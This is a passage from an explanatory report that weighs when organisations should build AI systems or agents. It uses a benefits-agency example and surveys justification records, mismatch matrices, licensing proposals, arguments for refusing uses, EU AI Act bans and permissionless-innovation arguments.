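Programming often belongs in the "large benefit" box because code is slow to write but fairly quick to test. In the benefits example, a review costs $30 and a check costs $12, so the agency belongs in the same box. This assumes an officer can check a review properly without repeating it. If a proper check means going through the whole file again, the check also costs $30, and using the AI adds a dollar to the cost of each review.

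### The Agency Justification Record

In *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026) require a software team to complete a document, the Agency Justification Record, that gives the reason for making a system an agent. "Agency" here means the capacity to act. The team completes the record before choosing the system's design and keeps it so that anyone can later see why the system is an agent.

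Arora and colleagues start from the principle that a system should be no more complex or autonomous than its job requires. They set six criteria for using an agent and consider a task a strong candidate if it meets most of them. The alternatives to an agent include conventional software, a fixed workflow and a "prompted model", a language model that responds to an instruction but doesn't plan and carry out a series of actions.

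The paper applies the criteria to two example systems. The first prepares hospital patients for discharge. In it, a coordinating agent directs three others, which compare medication lists, deal with insurers and appointments, and draft instructions for the patient. The second system reviews changes to a company's software and posts comments for the developers.

| Criterion | Hospital discharge agent | Code review agent |
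|---|---|---|
| Open-ended task: nobody can reliably fix the steps or their order in advance | Met: many exceptions across several systems | Not met: the checks are mostly known |
| Unstructured context: the work involves ordinary language or ambiguous information | Met: clinical notes and insurers' letters | Not met: structured code and explicit rules |
| Cross-system actions: the system has to inspect or change other systems | Met: patient records and insurers' systems | Not met: it only reads changes in one code store |
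| Evaluable progress: someone can notice trouble before it causes harm | Met: staff can see whether medication lists agree and a clinician has signed | Met: developers can judge the comments |
| Bounded risk: the team can specify limits on the harm | Met: nothing is final without a clinician | Met: a developer checks comments before they appear |
| Advantage over the baseline: the team sets a measurable threshold and plans how to test it | Met: at least 20% less delay and fewer medication errors over 90 patient episodes | Not met: too little gain expected |

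The discharge agent meets all six criteria, so Arora and colleagues accept it. The code review agent meets only two, so they recommend a prompted model instead, which is still AI. A team could complete the record honestly and still use a language model for a task that a ten-line rule could do, so it should also compare the language model with options that don't use AI.

The sixth criterion is the most useful addition to the tests described so far. A team can't measure a system's advantage before building it, so it commits in advance to a measure, a threshold and a test plan. If the discharge agent then reduces delays by only 5%, its supporters can't claim that 5% was the target.

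Arora and colleagues also list conditions that disqualify an agent however many criteria it meets:

- A fixed workflow already does the job adequately.
- Nobody can verify the outcomes.
- The actions are irreversible or high-stakes.
- The team wants several agents because the design looks neat, without demonstrated gains.

The hospital example seems to conflict with two conditions on this list. Sending a patient home on the wrong medication is a high-stakes error, and the design uses four agents whose gains nobody has demonstrated. Arora and colleagues don't explain why neither condition applies. They would probably say the stakes are acceptable because a clinician signs every discharge, so the agent never takes the dangerous step itself. That is reasonable, but it means a team can get almost any dangerous project past the condition by adding an approval step. It is harder to see how they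 would justify using four agents.

If the team can justify an agent, it writes a companion document, the Agentic Delegation Policy, which sorts the agent's possible actions into three tiers of authority:

- **Autonomous:** the agent acts without human review. The discharge agent may read a patient's chart and compare medication lists.
- **Advisory:** the agent proposes an action and waits for approval. It may draft discharge instructions for a clinician.
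- **Prohibited:** the agent may never take the action, whatever instructions it receives. It may not sign a discharge order or change a standing medication order.

Dayos, the company with the automated help desk, sorts whole jobs into tiers, whereas Arora and colleagues sort the actions within a job. Their policy also specifies what the agent may remember, when it must hand over to a person and when it must stop. For instance, the discharge agent must stop if information is still missing from a chart after two hours. Without such a rule, an agent may keep trying.

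Arora and colleagues developed both documents in consultation with two senior practitioners, one from healthcare. They haven't yet tested either document on real projects, but they name this testing as the next step. So there is no evidence that teams using the record build fewer unnecessary agents rather than just learning to write better justifications.

### The benefits agency's record

Most of the agency's reviews would fail the criteria on open-ended tasks and unstructured context. An officer looks up what someone earned, works out what they should have received and compares it with what they got, in the same order each time. Conventional software can do this, and a prompted model can pull the figures out of a payslip. A few cases are messier, such as a claimant with three casual jobs, a gap in the records and a letter disputing the dates. These may need several rounds of searching,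 and an agent could be worth using for them.

The agency can only partly evaluate progress. It learns about a wrong demand when someone appeals, but some people pay money they don't owe without complaining. To find those mistakes, it would have to investigate a random sample of demands.

Whether the risk is bounded depends on who sends the demand. If the AI sends it, the AI is taking a high-stakes action by itself, so one of the disqualifying conditions rules out full autonomy no matter how accurate the AI is. If an officer has to approve each demand, the agency can make the same argument as the hospital.

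The forecast is that the AI working alone would reduce wrong demands from the baseline of 4% to 3%. That is a 25% reduction, which exceeds the hospital's target of 20%, but the agency has just ruled out letting the AI work alone. It has no figure for the AI with an officer checking, so it would need to set a threshold for that arrangement and test it.

The record therefore leads to conventional software for the simple reviews, a prompted model for reading documents and possibly an agent for the messy cases. The agent could read files and do calculations by itself. It could propose a demand to an officer but could never send one or deduct money from a benefit payment.

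### Giving the AI an easier job

A team can have a good reason for using AI and still choose a job that AI can't do well enough. *AI Mismatches* (Saxena, Jung and colleagues, 2025) compares the performance a job requires with the performance a team can realistically expect, before anyone starts building. Voicemail transcription software can get some words wrong and still be useful, because people can usually work out the meaning, but software that transcribes a trial can't, because the exact words matter.

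Saxena and colleagues analysed 774 AI cases. Their introduction describes all of these as cases of harm, but their account of the method lists only 261 cases of harm (after they merged similar incidents), along with 64 widely used applications and 449 industry case studies. They left out deliberate misuse, such as deepfake pornography, to focus on systems that went wrong even when people used them as intended. Five researchers labelled the possible causes and spent 12 months sorting them into seven matrices. Each matrix is a three-by-three grid where a team marks its idea to see how risky it looks.

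| Matrix | What the team compares |
|---|---|
| Required performance | Expected performance, and the minimum that would be useful and safe |
| Disparate performance | Expected differences in performance between groups, and how important it is to avoid them |
| Cost of errors | Expected performance, and how serious the consequences of an error are |
| Data quality | The quality of the available data, and how well the task tolerates poor data |
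| Model unobservables | How important the facts missing from the data are, and how much their absence affects performance |
| Expectation of errors | How often users expect errors, and how many they can tolerate |
| Error detection and mitigation | How easy errors are to spot, and how much work it takes to deal with them |

The top three matrices contain the main judgments, and the other four help a team make them. For example, a team that expects excellent performance may lower that expectation after looking at its data.

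Two Thomson Reuters products show that AI fraud detection can suit one job and not another. CLEAR looks for fraud in financial transactions. Its data is fairly clean, and it can hold a suspicious payment until a professional reviews it, so moderate performance is enough. Fraud Detect looks for fraud in applications for public benefits, using government records, credit reports, housing records and social media. It can automatically deny or suspend a claim, so it needs excellent performance, but its data is much worse.

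Saxena and colleagues blame Fraud Detect for leaving about 600,000 people in California without essential services, apparently in the same episode that Srinivasan and Laird describe. They write that it denied more than half of legitimate claims, but they probably meant that more than half of the claims it denied were legitimate, since 600,000 is a little over half of the 1.1 million claims that California invalidated. Those figures don't show what share of all legitimate claims was denied.

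Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has used similar technology for two jobs, and mistakes generally do less harm in the second. Its Allegheny Family Screening Tool estimates the risk that a child will enter foster care within two years, and hotline workers use the score when they decide whether to investigate a family. A mistake could break up a family or leave a child in danger. The county later introduced Hello Baby, which makes a similar prediction from similar records but uses it to offer support to parents of newborns. Parents can decline, and families that the system misses can still get basic services. Most mistakes only lead the county to tell a family about help it doesn't need.

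Saxena and colleagues conclude that moderate performance can often create value with little harm if errors are mild, expected by users and easy to fix. They present this as an early insight, and the evidence for it is at most suggestive. They already knew how their paired examples had turned out when they placed them on the matrices, so it isn't surprising that the failures fell in the risky areas. A better test would be to have teams place new projects on the matrices, then check a few years later which ones had caused harm.

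Still, the idea gives the benefits agency an option that the harm-based tests leave out. The AI could write to claimants when their reported earnings look out of date, before the agency overpays them by much, instead of demanding money back. Suppose it sends 100,000 letters a year, 10% of them are unnecessary, and each unnecessary letter costs someone $10 worth of time and worry. The harm would come to $100,000 a year, compared with $4.5 million if the AI sends demands by itself, even though the AI would be wrong more than three times as often. The agency would still need officers to recover money it has already overpaid.

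### Unlawful until justified

All these tests let the organisation that wants the AI judge its own reasons. Malgieri and Pasquale (2023), in *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence*, would give the decision to a public authority. High-risk AI would be unlawful until its developer obtained a licence, and the developer would have to prove that the system met requirements for security, non-discrimination, accuracy, appropriateness and correctability. Their earlier paper, *From Transparency to Justification* (2022), proposed a "presumption of unlawfulness" for high-risk models.

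Malgieri and Pasquale build on EU data protection law, under which an organisation that processes personal data must be able to show that it complies. They infer that algorithmic decisions should count as illegal until the organisation justifies them. The EU AI Act already requires an assessment before a high-risk system goes on sale, but they found the draft version too narrow. They want a broader principle of fairness and want developers to publish the justification or a summary of it. Audits and licence renewals would catch developers who meet the standards once and later stop meeting them.

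Malgieri and Pasquale argue for acting early partly because people can come to depend on a system. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority acted against Replika, a companion chatbot, and some users were distressed to lose it. Malgieri and Pasquale think the authority was right to act, but by then either banning the chatbot or leaving it alone could harm people. A regulator that had examined the chatbot before its release wouldn't have faced that choice.

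Licensing deals with self-interested judgments better than a form the builder fills in, but it is worse at testing whether anyone needs the AI. A developer might have to discuss alternatives under "appropriateness", but Malgieri and Pasquale don't separately require a comparison with simpler methods. The benefits agency's system could be secure, accurate and fair and still do less good than up-to-date earnings records.

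They accept that licensing every high-risk system at once may be impractical. They would start with the most troubling practices of the largest companies, and suggest that basic proof of fairness, accuracy and validity could become compulsory once a system affects more than a million people. The benefits agency does 100,000 reviews a year, so its system would probably be exempt at first, unless the vendor sold the same system to ten other agencies of that size. A threshold based on numbers alone would also exempt a system that affects few people but severely harms each person whose case it gets wrong.

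### Proving an advantage before building

One objection is that nobody can prove a system's advantages before building it. If so, requiring proof amounts to a ban, and any benefits the AI would have brought are lost or delayed. The UK Government acknowledged in its 2019 guidance that the precise benefits of an AI project can be hard to specify. It suggested analysing the data first to see how hard the problem is, then basing the business case on a small proof of concept.

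So the builder needs only a plausible reason, a threshold and a small trial to start, not proof. In *Five questions to ask before building an AI agent*, the British innovation foundation Nesta describes its work on an agent to handle heat pump installers' correspondence with electricity network companies. An application can take weeks, so testing the final outcome is slow. The team therefore broke the process into steps and hand-labelled the correct action at each step in real email threads. It could then compare the agent's choices with the labels.

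The team was also surprised to learn from the prototype that installers sometimes clicked through the approval steps without reading the details, because they thought the agent would run on autopilot. A team that had only filled in a form would probably have recorded those approvals as a safeguard.

A trial has to be large enough that luck is unlikely to decide whether a system meets the threshold. Suppose the benefits agency tests the AI, with an officer checking its work, on old files for which experts have established the right answer. It borrows the hospital's target and requires at least 20% fewer wrong demands than its officers make alone, which means a rate of 3.2% or lower. The table shows how often the arrangement would pass by chance because of which files happened to be in the trial.

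| Files in the trial | Most wrong demands allowed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 4%, the same as officers alone | Chance of passing if the true rate is 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 2 | 30% | 49% |
| 1,000 | 32 | 11% | 69% |
| 5,000 | 160 | Under 1% | 81% |

Setting a threshold in advance stops a team from changing it later, but an arrangement can still pass by chance. With 90 files, an arrangement that brings no improvement passes almost a third of the time, and one that brings a real improvement fails about half the time. Ninety episodes may be enough for the hospital to measure delays, which affect many patients, but not rare errors.

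The larger trial is still cheap compared with the system. Running 5,000 files through the AI and an officer costs $65,000, at $13 each. If experts have to re-examine every file to find the right answer, that adds $150,000, at $30 each. The agency expects to save $1.7 million a year by moving from officers alone to the AI with an officer checking, so the savings would cover the full $215,000 in less than seven weeks.

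Some of the evidence a buyer would like isn't available. Arora and colleagues cite the 2025 AI Agent Index, in which 25 of 30 deployed agents had no published internal safety evaluation and 23 had no third-party testing, so an agency that buys its AI will often have to run the trial itself. It also shouldn't put a successful prototype straight into service. The UK Government's *AI Insights* guidance on agents, updated in December 2025, identifies this as a common cause of failure, because teams assume a system that works in a demonstration is finished.

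A more serious problem is that this view requires a justification for the AI system but not for the existing arrangement. Nobody has asked the benefits agency's officers to justify their own wrong demands. Sometimes nobody is doing the work at all. Nesta also built an agent to flag suspicious nutrition data. Without it, a nutritionist would have had to check thousands of rows by hand, which realistically nobody was going to do. An agent that caught half of the errors would be an improvement.

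Srinivasan and Laird partly deal with this by having agencies include the status quo among the options and measure how well it works. The agency should also decide before the trial what it will do if the result is unclear. If it goes back to officers working alone, it treats a lack of evidence about the AI as evidence in favour of the officers. It could instead extend the trial to more old files and spend the $200,000 on better earnings records while its officers continue to send the demands.

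## View three: rule some uses out, however well the AI performs

Most of the tests so far give the benefits agency some way to get an AI system approved, such as reducing the system's autonomy, adding safeguards or passing a trial. People who hold the third view think some proposals should fail whatever the trial finds. A system that gave out school places by ethnic origin would be just as wrong if it were 99% accurate.

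There are three different reasons for refusing, and better technology affects them differently.

| Reason for refusing | Example | Would a more accurate system change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| The task needs human judgement or responsibility | Deciding whether a defendant is guilty | No, because accuracy was never the objection |
| The aim is unjust | Giving out school places by ethnic origin | No, and it could make things worse |
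| The possible harm is too great | Letting software launch missiles | Perhaps, if the chance of error fell far enough |

An organisation that decides against a use of AI should write down why. Otherwise it won't know whether to reconsider when a better model comes out.

### Tasks that need a person

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, made the best-known argument about human judgement in his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). A decade earlier he had written ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning the user's statements into questions. His secretary had watched him work on it for months but still asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Some psychiatrists hoped programs like this could treat several hundred patients an hour.

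Weizenbaum thought they shouldn't, even if they could. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. A computer calculates, which means it gets from inputs to outputs by following rules.
2. Human judgement also draws on what people learn from living a human life, such as growing up in a family or fearing death. They can't put all of this into words, let alone into a program.
3. A computer might become very intelligent, but without such a life its intelligence would remain alien to human concerns.
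4. People therefore shouldn't give computers tasks that require wisdom.

Weizenbaum opposed replacing a person wherever the work depends on respect, understanding and love between people, including in therapy. He was also appalled when John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, asked what judges know that we can't tell a computer. Weizenbaum thought it would be wrong to make a computer a judge even if we could tell it everything judges know.

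The weak point is the step from the third claim to the fourth. If a program reaches the same decision as a wise judge, it isn't obvious why its history matters. The best answer is probably that a defendant is owed more than a correct result, and that whoever decides on a prison sentence should understand what prison means and have to answer for the decision. That is convincing for a prison sentence but much less so for adding up a claimant's wages. Weizenbaum gives no test for which tasks require wisdom, and McCarthy complained in a hostile review that vehement but vague moralising invites authoritarian abuse.

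### Refusing to build

Other people refuse because they object to what the system is for. In 2020 the American Institute of Architects prohibited its members from designing execution chambers or cells for prolonged solitary confinement. Campaigners had argued that whether people should be in prison at all matters more than how well the prison is designed. Prospect's *Want to stop harmful tech?* (2023) compares this with a change of mind by Chelsea Barabas, then a doctoral student at MIT.

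Barabas was working with a team to improve the algorithms that recommend whether to release a defendant before trial. Community organisers persuaded her that even a better algorithm would help sustain an unjust system by treating the defendant as the source of the risk. The team then built a tool that instead estimated the risk of a judge unlawfully depriving someone of their liberty.

So Barabas's team objected only to using prediction against defendants. A suitability test that covers only accuracy, cost and safeguards would miss this objection, because both tools could score equally well.

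The usual reply is harm reduction. If courts are going to use risk scores anyway, it may be better for careful people to build them. This depends largely on whether refusing stops the project. A rule that binds a whole profession might stop it, but an engineer who resigns may be replaced by someone less worried about defendants. In *When not to design, build, or deploy*, a summary of a conference session, Barocas, Biega and colleagues (2020) link the question to how societies decide together which technologies they need and want.

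Legislators can refuse a use of AI on everyone's behalf. More than 20 US cities and states have banned or restricted police use of facial recognition, Prospect reports, though some later reversed those decisions. In Michigan, police held Robert Williams for 30 hours after a system wrongly matched him to blurry footage of a thief. A more accurate system might have spared him, but it would not satisfy people who object to surveillance that leads to the poor being punished more often than the rich.

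### The case against predicting people's futures

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) criticises systems that use machine learning to predict a future outcome for an individual and help decide what happens to them. It argues that these systems fail to deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency their developers promise, a criticism that doesn't depend on whether a system's aim is just. Software that marks essays by imitating human graders doesn't count, because it predicts nothing about the student's future.

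They find seven recurring flaws. The examples below come from the paper and Wang and colleagues' project page.

| Flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | A court sets higher bail because it expects someone to reoffend, and the higher bail makes reoffending more likely |
| The system predicts a poor stand-in for what matters | ImpactPro predicts healthcare costs in place of medical need, but people with poor access to care cost less |
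| The training data don't match the place of use | In some areas that use the Public Safety Assessment, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in its training data, so courts detain too many people |
| Social outcomes are hard to predict | COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, had 137 pieces of information and did about as well as a simple model with two |
| Errors fall unequally on different groups | If two groups reoffend at different rates, a score that means the same thing for both will wrongly flag more people in one of them |
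| People can't effectively challenge the result | A Dutch algorithm wrongly accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud, often using incorrect data |
| People change their behaviour to suit the score | A proposed score for allocating kidneys would have given patients a reason to neglect their own |

The gap between predictions and decisions is the hardest to fix with a better model. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella needs only a forecast, since the umbrella doesn't affect the rain. Wang and colleagues found no policy problems like this, although supporters of prediction argue that there are many. A college may correctly predict that a student will drop out, but extra tutoring won't help if the student is leaving to move to another city. The college needs to know who would benefit from tutoring, which usually requires an experiment.

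The evidence is less complete than the table suggests. Wang and colleagues searched 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples and examined eight, which cover bail, child welfare, hiring, dropping out of college, loans, suicide risk, medical care and life insurance. In the February 2023 draft, they find that all seven flaws apply to all eight systems, but the evidence for 34 of the 56 combinations is only partial or circumstantial. They attribute this largely to secretive developers and a lack of published research. They also chose the eight for their serious consequences and wide use, so the results may not hold for the other 39.

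The draft calls these systems "presumptively illegitimate", so the developer has to justify them, and it gives 27 questions to answer. It doesn't call for an outright ban. This resembles Malgieri and Pasquale's presumption of unlawfulness, but it applies to a specific use of machine learning. In the abstract of the journal version, Wang and colleagues (2024) say instead that such systems fail on their own terms.

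How much justification they require depends on the case. A travel agency that predicts who might want a holiday and sends them an advert needs very little. They require more if a government runs the system, people can't go elsewhere, the consequences are severe, or the decision imposes a burden such as detention.

### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) rules out full autonomy because of the possible harm. The paper, from the AI model-hosting company Hugging Face, puts agents on a five-level scale. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At higher levels, the model chooses between paths, then picks tools, then decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the highest level, which the paper calls full autonomy, the model writes new code and runs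 it.

They collected claims about agents from research, marketing and news, and sorted them under 14 values, such as accuracy and privacy. They then considered how greater autonomy affects each value. They found that the risks grow for privacy, safety and security, while both risks and benefits grow for efficiency and helpfulness. They conclude that full autonomy has "no clear benefit" and many foreseeable harms.

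Rising risk alone doesn't show where to stop, so the argument depends on what is special about writing code. Mitchell and colleagues argue that at the lower four levels developers control the code an agent can use and can, for instance, block the agent from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes its own code could create security holes that nobody foresaw. Mitchell and colleagues also recall a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. People discovered the error by checking other warning systems.

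This is a good argument for limiting autonomy but not for rejecting AI altogether, because Mitchell and colleagues recommend semi-autonomous systems that leave people some control. They would apply the same limit to artificial general intelligence if anyone develops it.

The case for banning the top level altogether is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues' claim of "no clear benefit" is hard to reconcile with their own analysis, in which some benefits grow with autonomy. They also don't measure how often agents at each level cause harm. A developer can restore much of the lost control by letting an agent write and run code only on an isolated computer with no internet connection and no real customer data. Such an agent might not count as fully autonomous under their definition, which refers to code "beyond predefined constraints".

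They also draw the line in a different place from where the benefits agency has to draw it. An AI that sends demands with no officer checking them is fully autonomous in the sense that matters to claimants. But if it uses only the tools its developers gave it, it reaches the fourth level at most, and the proposed ban doesn't cover it.

### What EU law prohibits

The EU has both kinds of limit. Article 5 of the AI Act bans certain uses, and Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions made without human involvement.

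Hogan Lovells' *The EU AI Act Prohibited AI Practices* (2024) lists the eight original bans in Article 5. Most have conditions or exceptions that make them narrower than they sound.

| Banned use | What narrows the ban |
|---|---|
| Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques | They must distort behaviour and cause significant harm, or be likely to |
| Exploiting someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation | The same conditions apply |
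| Social scoring | The resulting bad treatment must be unjustified, disproportionate or unrelated to the original data |
| Predicting whether someone will commit a crime | The prediction must rest solely on profiling or personality traits |
| Scraping images to build facial recognition databases | The scraping must be untargeted |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Medical and safety uses are exempt |
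| Inferring sensitive traits from biometric data | The ban covers listed traits, such as race and religion |
| Live biometric identification by police in public places | Police may still search for particular victims, prevent imminent threats and identify suspects in serious crimes |

Some of these bans depend on harm. Under the wording reproduced in RGPD's *Prohibited AI practices*, manipulation is banned only if it causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The ban on inferring emotions at work is closer to unconditional, since an employer can't avoid it by showing that the software reads faces perfectly. The ban on social scoring is mostly about unjust aims. Taylor Wessing (2025), a law firm, gives the example of offering public services only to people with a certain political affiliation.

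The EU has since added two bans, which took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). One covers AI systems that produce realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without their explicit consent, and the other covers child sexual abuse material. A company that breaks either ban can be fined €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

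Even these bans have limits. The amending regulation's preamble allows doctors to use such images in an emergency to diagnose a patient who can't consent. It also lets testers check whether a system will produce child abuse material. A system that wasn't designed to produce banned material, such as a general image generator, can stay on the market if the company takes "reasonable and adequate" measures to prevent it from doing so.

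Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. If an organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

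Putting an employee at the end of the process doesn't always avoid Article 22. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's automated score can itself be the decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

The July 2026 changes to the AI Act didn't alter this right. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) still provides that the Act "shall not affect" the GDPR. A separate bill, which the Commission proposed in November 2025, would reword Article 22 as a list of conditions under which organisations may make solely automated decisions.

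### What people want to delegate

A society might also rule out uses because people don't want them. In an early survey of these preferences, *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, Lubars and Tan (2019) collected 992 usable responses from US workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Each respondent considered one of 100 tasks and chose whether to do it without AI, lead with AI help, let the AI lead with human help, or leave it entirely to the AI.

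The most popular answer was for a person to lead and AI to help. On a scale from 1 (no AI) to 4 (AI alone), jury duty averaged 1.4, judging a defendant's risk of reoffending 1.8, and scheduling an important business meeting 3. None of the 100 tasks averaged 3.5 or more, the level Lubars and Tan counted as an overall preference for full automation.

That last result is weaker than it sounds. Each task got only four or five responses in each of the survey's two versions, one about doing the task yourself and one about asking someone else to do it. With five responses, at least three people would have to choose "AI alone" for the average to reach 3.5. Respondents also disagreed a lot, including about cleaning the house and breaking up with a partner. Trust in the AI's ability correlated most strongly with willingness to delegate, so some of these preferences may change as AI improves.

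*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger survey, run at Stanford between January and May 2025. In it, 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations rated tasks from their own jobs, 844 in all, by how much they would want an AI to do each one if it could do the whole task. For 46.1% of tasks, the average rating was above the midpoint of the scale, even after workers had considered whether they enjoyed the task and might lose their job. In arts, design and media, the figure was only 17.1%.

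Shao and colleagues also asked 52 AI experts what was technically possible. The researchers advise caution with tasks that AI could do but workers didn't want to hand over, which they call the "red light" zone. On 47.5% of tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than the experts considered necessary. In 47 of the 104 occupations, workers most often preferred an equal partnership with AI. Editors were the only occupation in which workers mainly considered continuous human involvement essential.

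The reasons matter more for this view than the totals. When Shao and colleagues asked how workers imagined using AI each day, 28% expressed fears or other negative feelings. Of those, 45% doubted that AI was accurate or reliable, 23% feared losing their job, and 16.3% mentioned missing human qualities. So fewer than 5% of all workers raised anything like Weizenbaum's objection unprompted. Better systems could reduce the doubts about accuracy, but they would probably increase the fears about jobs.

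Neither survey is enough to decide what a benefits agency should do. Officers may be delighted to hand over a tedious review, but claimants receive the demands that result from it.

### What happens after a refusal

Refusing an AI system usually leaves an existing arrangement in place, and that arrangement may be bad. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that human judgement is noisy, costly and biased, and that people don't have to state the goals behind it. A judge who can't use a risk score still has to guess who will reoffend. Machines sometimes do better than people in comparisons, and a biased program may be easier to correct than a biased judge.

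Weizenbaum's rule has trouble with this too. It is based on comparing a program with a therapist, but someone facing a year on a waiting list is choosing between a program and nobody. Ruling out the program wouldn't give them the human understanding that Weizenbaum thought therapy requires.

People who refuse can reply that they want to change the arrangement as well. Barabas writes that "refusal is a beginning that starts with an end", and Wang and colleagues suggest several replacements for prediction. A university could hold a lottery among all applicants who meet a minimum standard, or an agency could make a scarce service available to everyone eligible. But Wang and colleagues accept that a flawed system might be legitimate if every alternative, including shutting it down, would cause other serious harm. That concession is sensible, and it means that refusing on these grounds requires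 a comparison with the alternatives, much like the one expected of builders under the second view.

Lists of banned uses also go out of date. Weizenbaum opposed research on automatic speech recognition, partly because it could make it cheap for governments to listen in on conversations. The worry was reasonable, but the same technology now gives deaf people live captions and lets people who can't type dictate letters. The EU's list, by contrast, was too short, and the EU had to add sexual deepfakes less than two years after the Act entered into force.

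A review date would help with bans based on possible harm. It makes less sense for bans on unjust aims, since a better model would not make it just to ration public services by political affiliation.

### The verdict on the benefits agency

Weizenbaum's argument gives little reason to keep most of the agency's work from a computer, because an ordinary review is a calculation. But an officer should decide, without a recommendation from the AI, whether to waive a debt for someone who is about to lose their flat.

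Wang and colleagues' criticism doesn't apply either, because the system looks only at past payments. It would apply if the agency used machine learning to choose whom to investigate by predicting who will commit fraud. Such a system would also meet all four conditions that call for a higher standard, including that a government would run it, claimants couldn't go elsewhere, and the result could be a severe burden. In the EU, it could break the ban on crime prediction if it relied solely on profiling.

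In the EU, Article 22 would stop the AI from sending demands by itself unless a law authorised this and provided safeguards. The agency could still use the AI if an officer really made the decision. Under this view, the agency should therefore use mixed control for ordinary reviews and no AI for waiving debts or predicting fraud.

Someone who shares Barabas's concerns might object to the reviews themselves, perhaps because the agency is chasing poor people for its own mistakes. That objection would apply to the officers' work too, but AI makes it more pressing by making reviews so cheap. If the agency doubled its reviews to 200,000 a year and let the AI work alone, it would spend only $200,000, compared with $3 million for its officers today. At a 3% error rate, the AI would send 6,000 wrong demands, 2,000 more than the officers send now. The agency should therefore decide how many reviews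 are justified before it finds out how little they could cost.

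## View four: build by default and correct later

Under the first three views, the benefits agency has to pass some kind of test before it may build. People who hold the fourth view would let the agency go ahead unless somebody can show the system is likely to do serious harm. They think that most harms from new technology are small and correctable, and that its benefits are hard to foresee.

They also think a test can do damage nobody notices. If an AI sends someone a wrong demand, that person can complain to a newspaper. If an officer sends the wrong demand, the claimant can't know that an AI the agency decided not to build would have got the case right.

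### Who has to prove what

*Permissionless Innovation* (Thierer, 2016) argues that people should be free to experiment with new technologies by default, and that society should deal with any problems as they appear. Thierer contrasts this with the *precautionary principle*, under which developers may not release an invention until they prove it will do no harm. He puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict a technology. He argues that people learn by trial and error, so rules that prevent every error also prevent learning.

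He accepts some exceptions, such as restrictions on uranium and bazookas. The first two columns below give his guide to when precaution makes sense, and the third applies it to the benefits agency.

| Precaution might make sense if harm is | It generally doesn't if harm is | A wrong demand for money |
|---|---|---|
| Highly probable | Highly improbable | Happens in 3% of reviews |
| Tangible | Intangible | Tangible |
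| Immediate | Distant | Fairly immediate |
| Irreversible | Reversible | Usually reversible, but not if someone loses their flat |
| Catastrophic | Trivial | Neither, though it can ruin one person's life |

The agency would probably get to build its system, because the harm is neither highly probable nor catastrophic. But the guide is unclear about how many of the five conditions a harm must meet. In R Street Institute's *Bottling Up Innovation, Adam Thierer’s Fight for Technological Freedom*, Thierer joins all five with "and", which would leave out unlikely disasters such as a reactor meltdown. He calls nuclear power the best example of an industry that excessive precaution destroyed. By contrast, *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, accepts precaution for nuclear power because a mistake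 could be catastrophic.

ITIF otherwise makes a similar argument. Its "innovation principle" is that most innovations benefit society and pose modest, reversible risks, so governments should rely on market forces and existing law, and add targeted rules only where these won't be enough and the potential harm is more than minor.

ITIF objects to holding AI to a higher standard than people, who also make many wrong decisions that nobody can appeal. It also opposes a general right to human review, because checking each decision removes much of the speed and saving that made AI worth using. Safeguards can also exclude people. A 2013 law in Washington, D.C., required a licensed driver in the front seat of every autonomous vehicle, so people whose disabilities prevent them from driving couldn't ride alone. ITIF would instead make operators check that their systems work as intended and correct any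 harm, with penalties that rise with the harm and the operator's negligence.

Thierer (2025) restated the case to a congressional subcommittee, contrasting America's "try-first" approach with Europe's "regulate-first" one. He urged Congress to stop states from requiring AI audits or algorithmic impact assessments to prevent discrimination. States could still punish harmful uses afterwards under general laws. In September 2026, he and Nicholas Thielman applied the argument to the most advanced AI in the R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism*. They oppose the bill's open-ended pause on AI development as destructive to growth, security and free speech. Supporters of a pause can reply that superintelligence may fall under Thierer's own exception for irreversible, catastrophic harm.

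An organisation can accept this view and still test its own ideas. Thierer objects to government-mandated precaution, but he writes that precaution may be far wiser when businesses and other groups choose it for themselves.

### What waiting could cost

The best-known estimate of the cost of delay is about self-driving cars. *The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017), a report for the research organisation RAND, compares letting people use the cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer.

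They modelled US road deaths in 500 scenarios, with different assumptions about how fast the cars improve, how quickly people switch to them, how much people drive, and whether ordinary cars also become safer. Waiting never led to fewer deaths in the long term. At best it led to about the same number, and at worst to more than half a million more.

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the scenarios in detail.

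| | Release early | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Year of release | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release | 10% better than human drivers | Nearly perfect |
| Later improvement | About 90% better by 2035 | Little left to make |
| Time until the cars do 80% of US driving | 40 years | 30 years |
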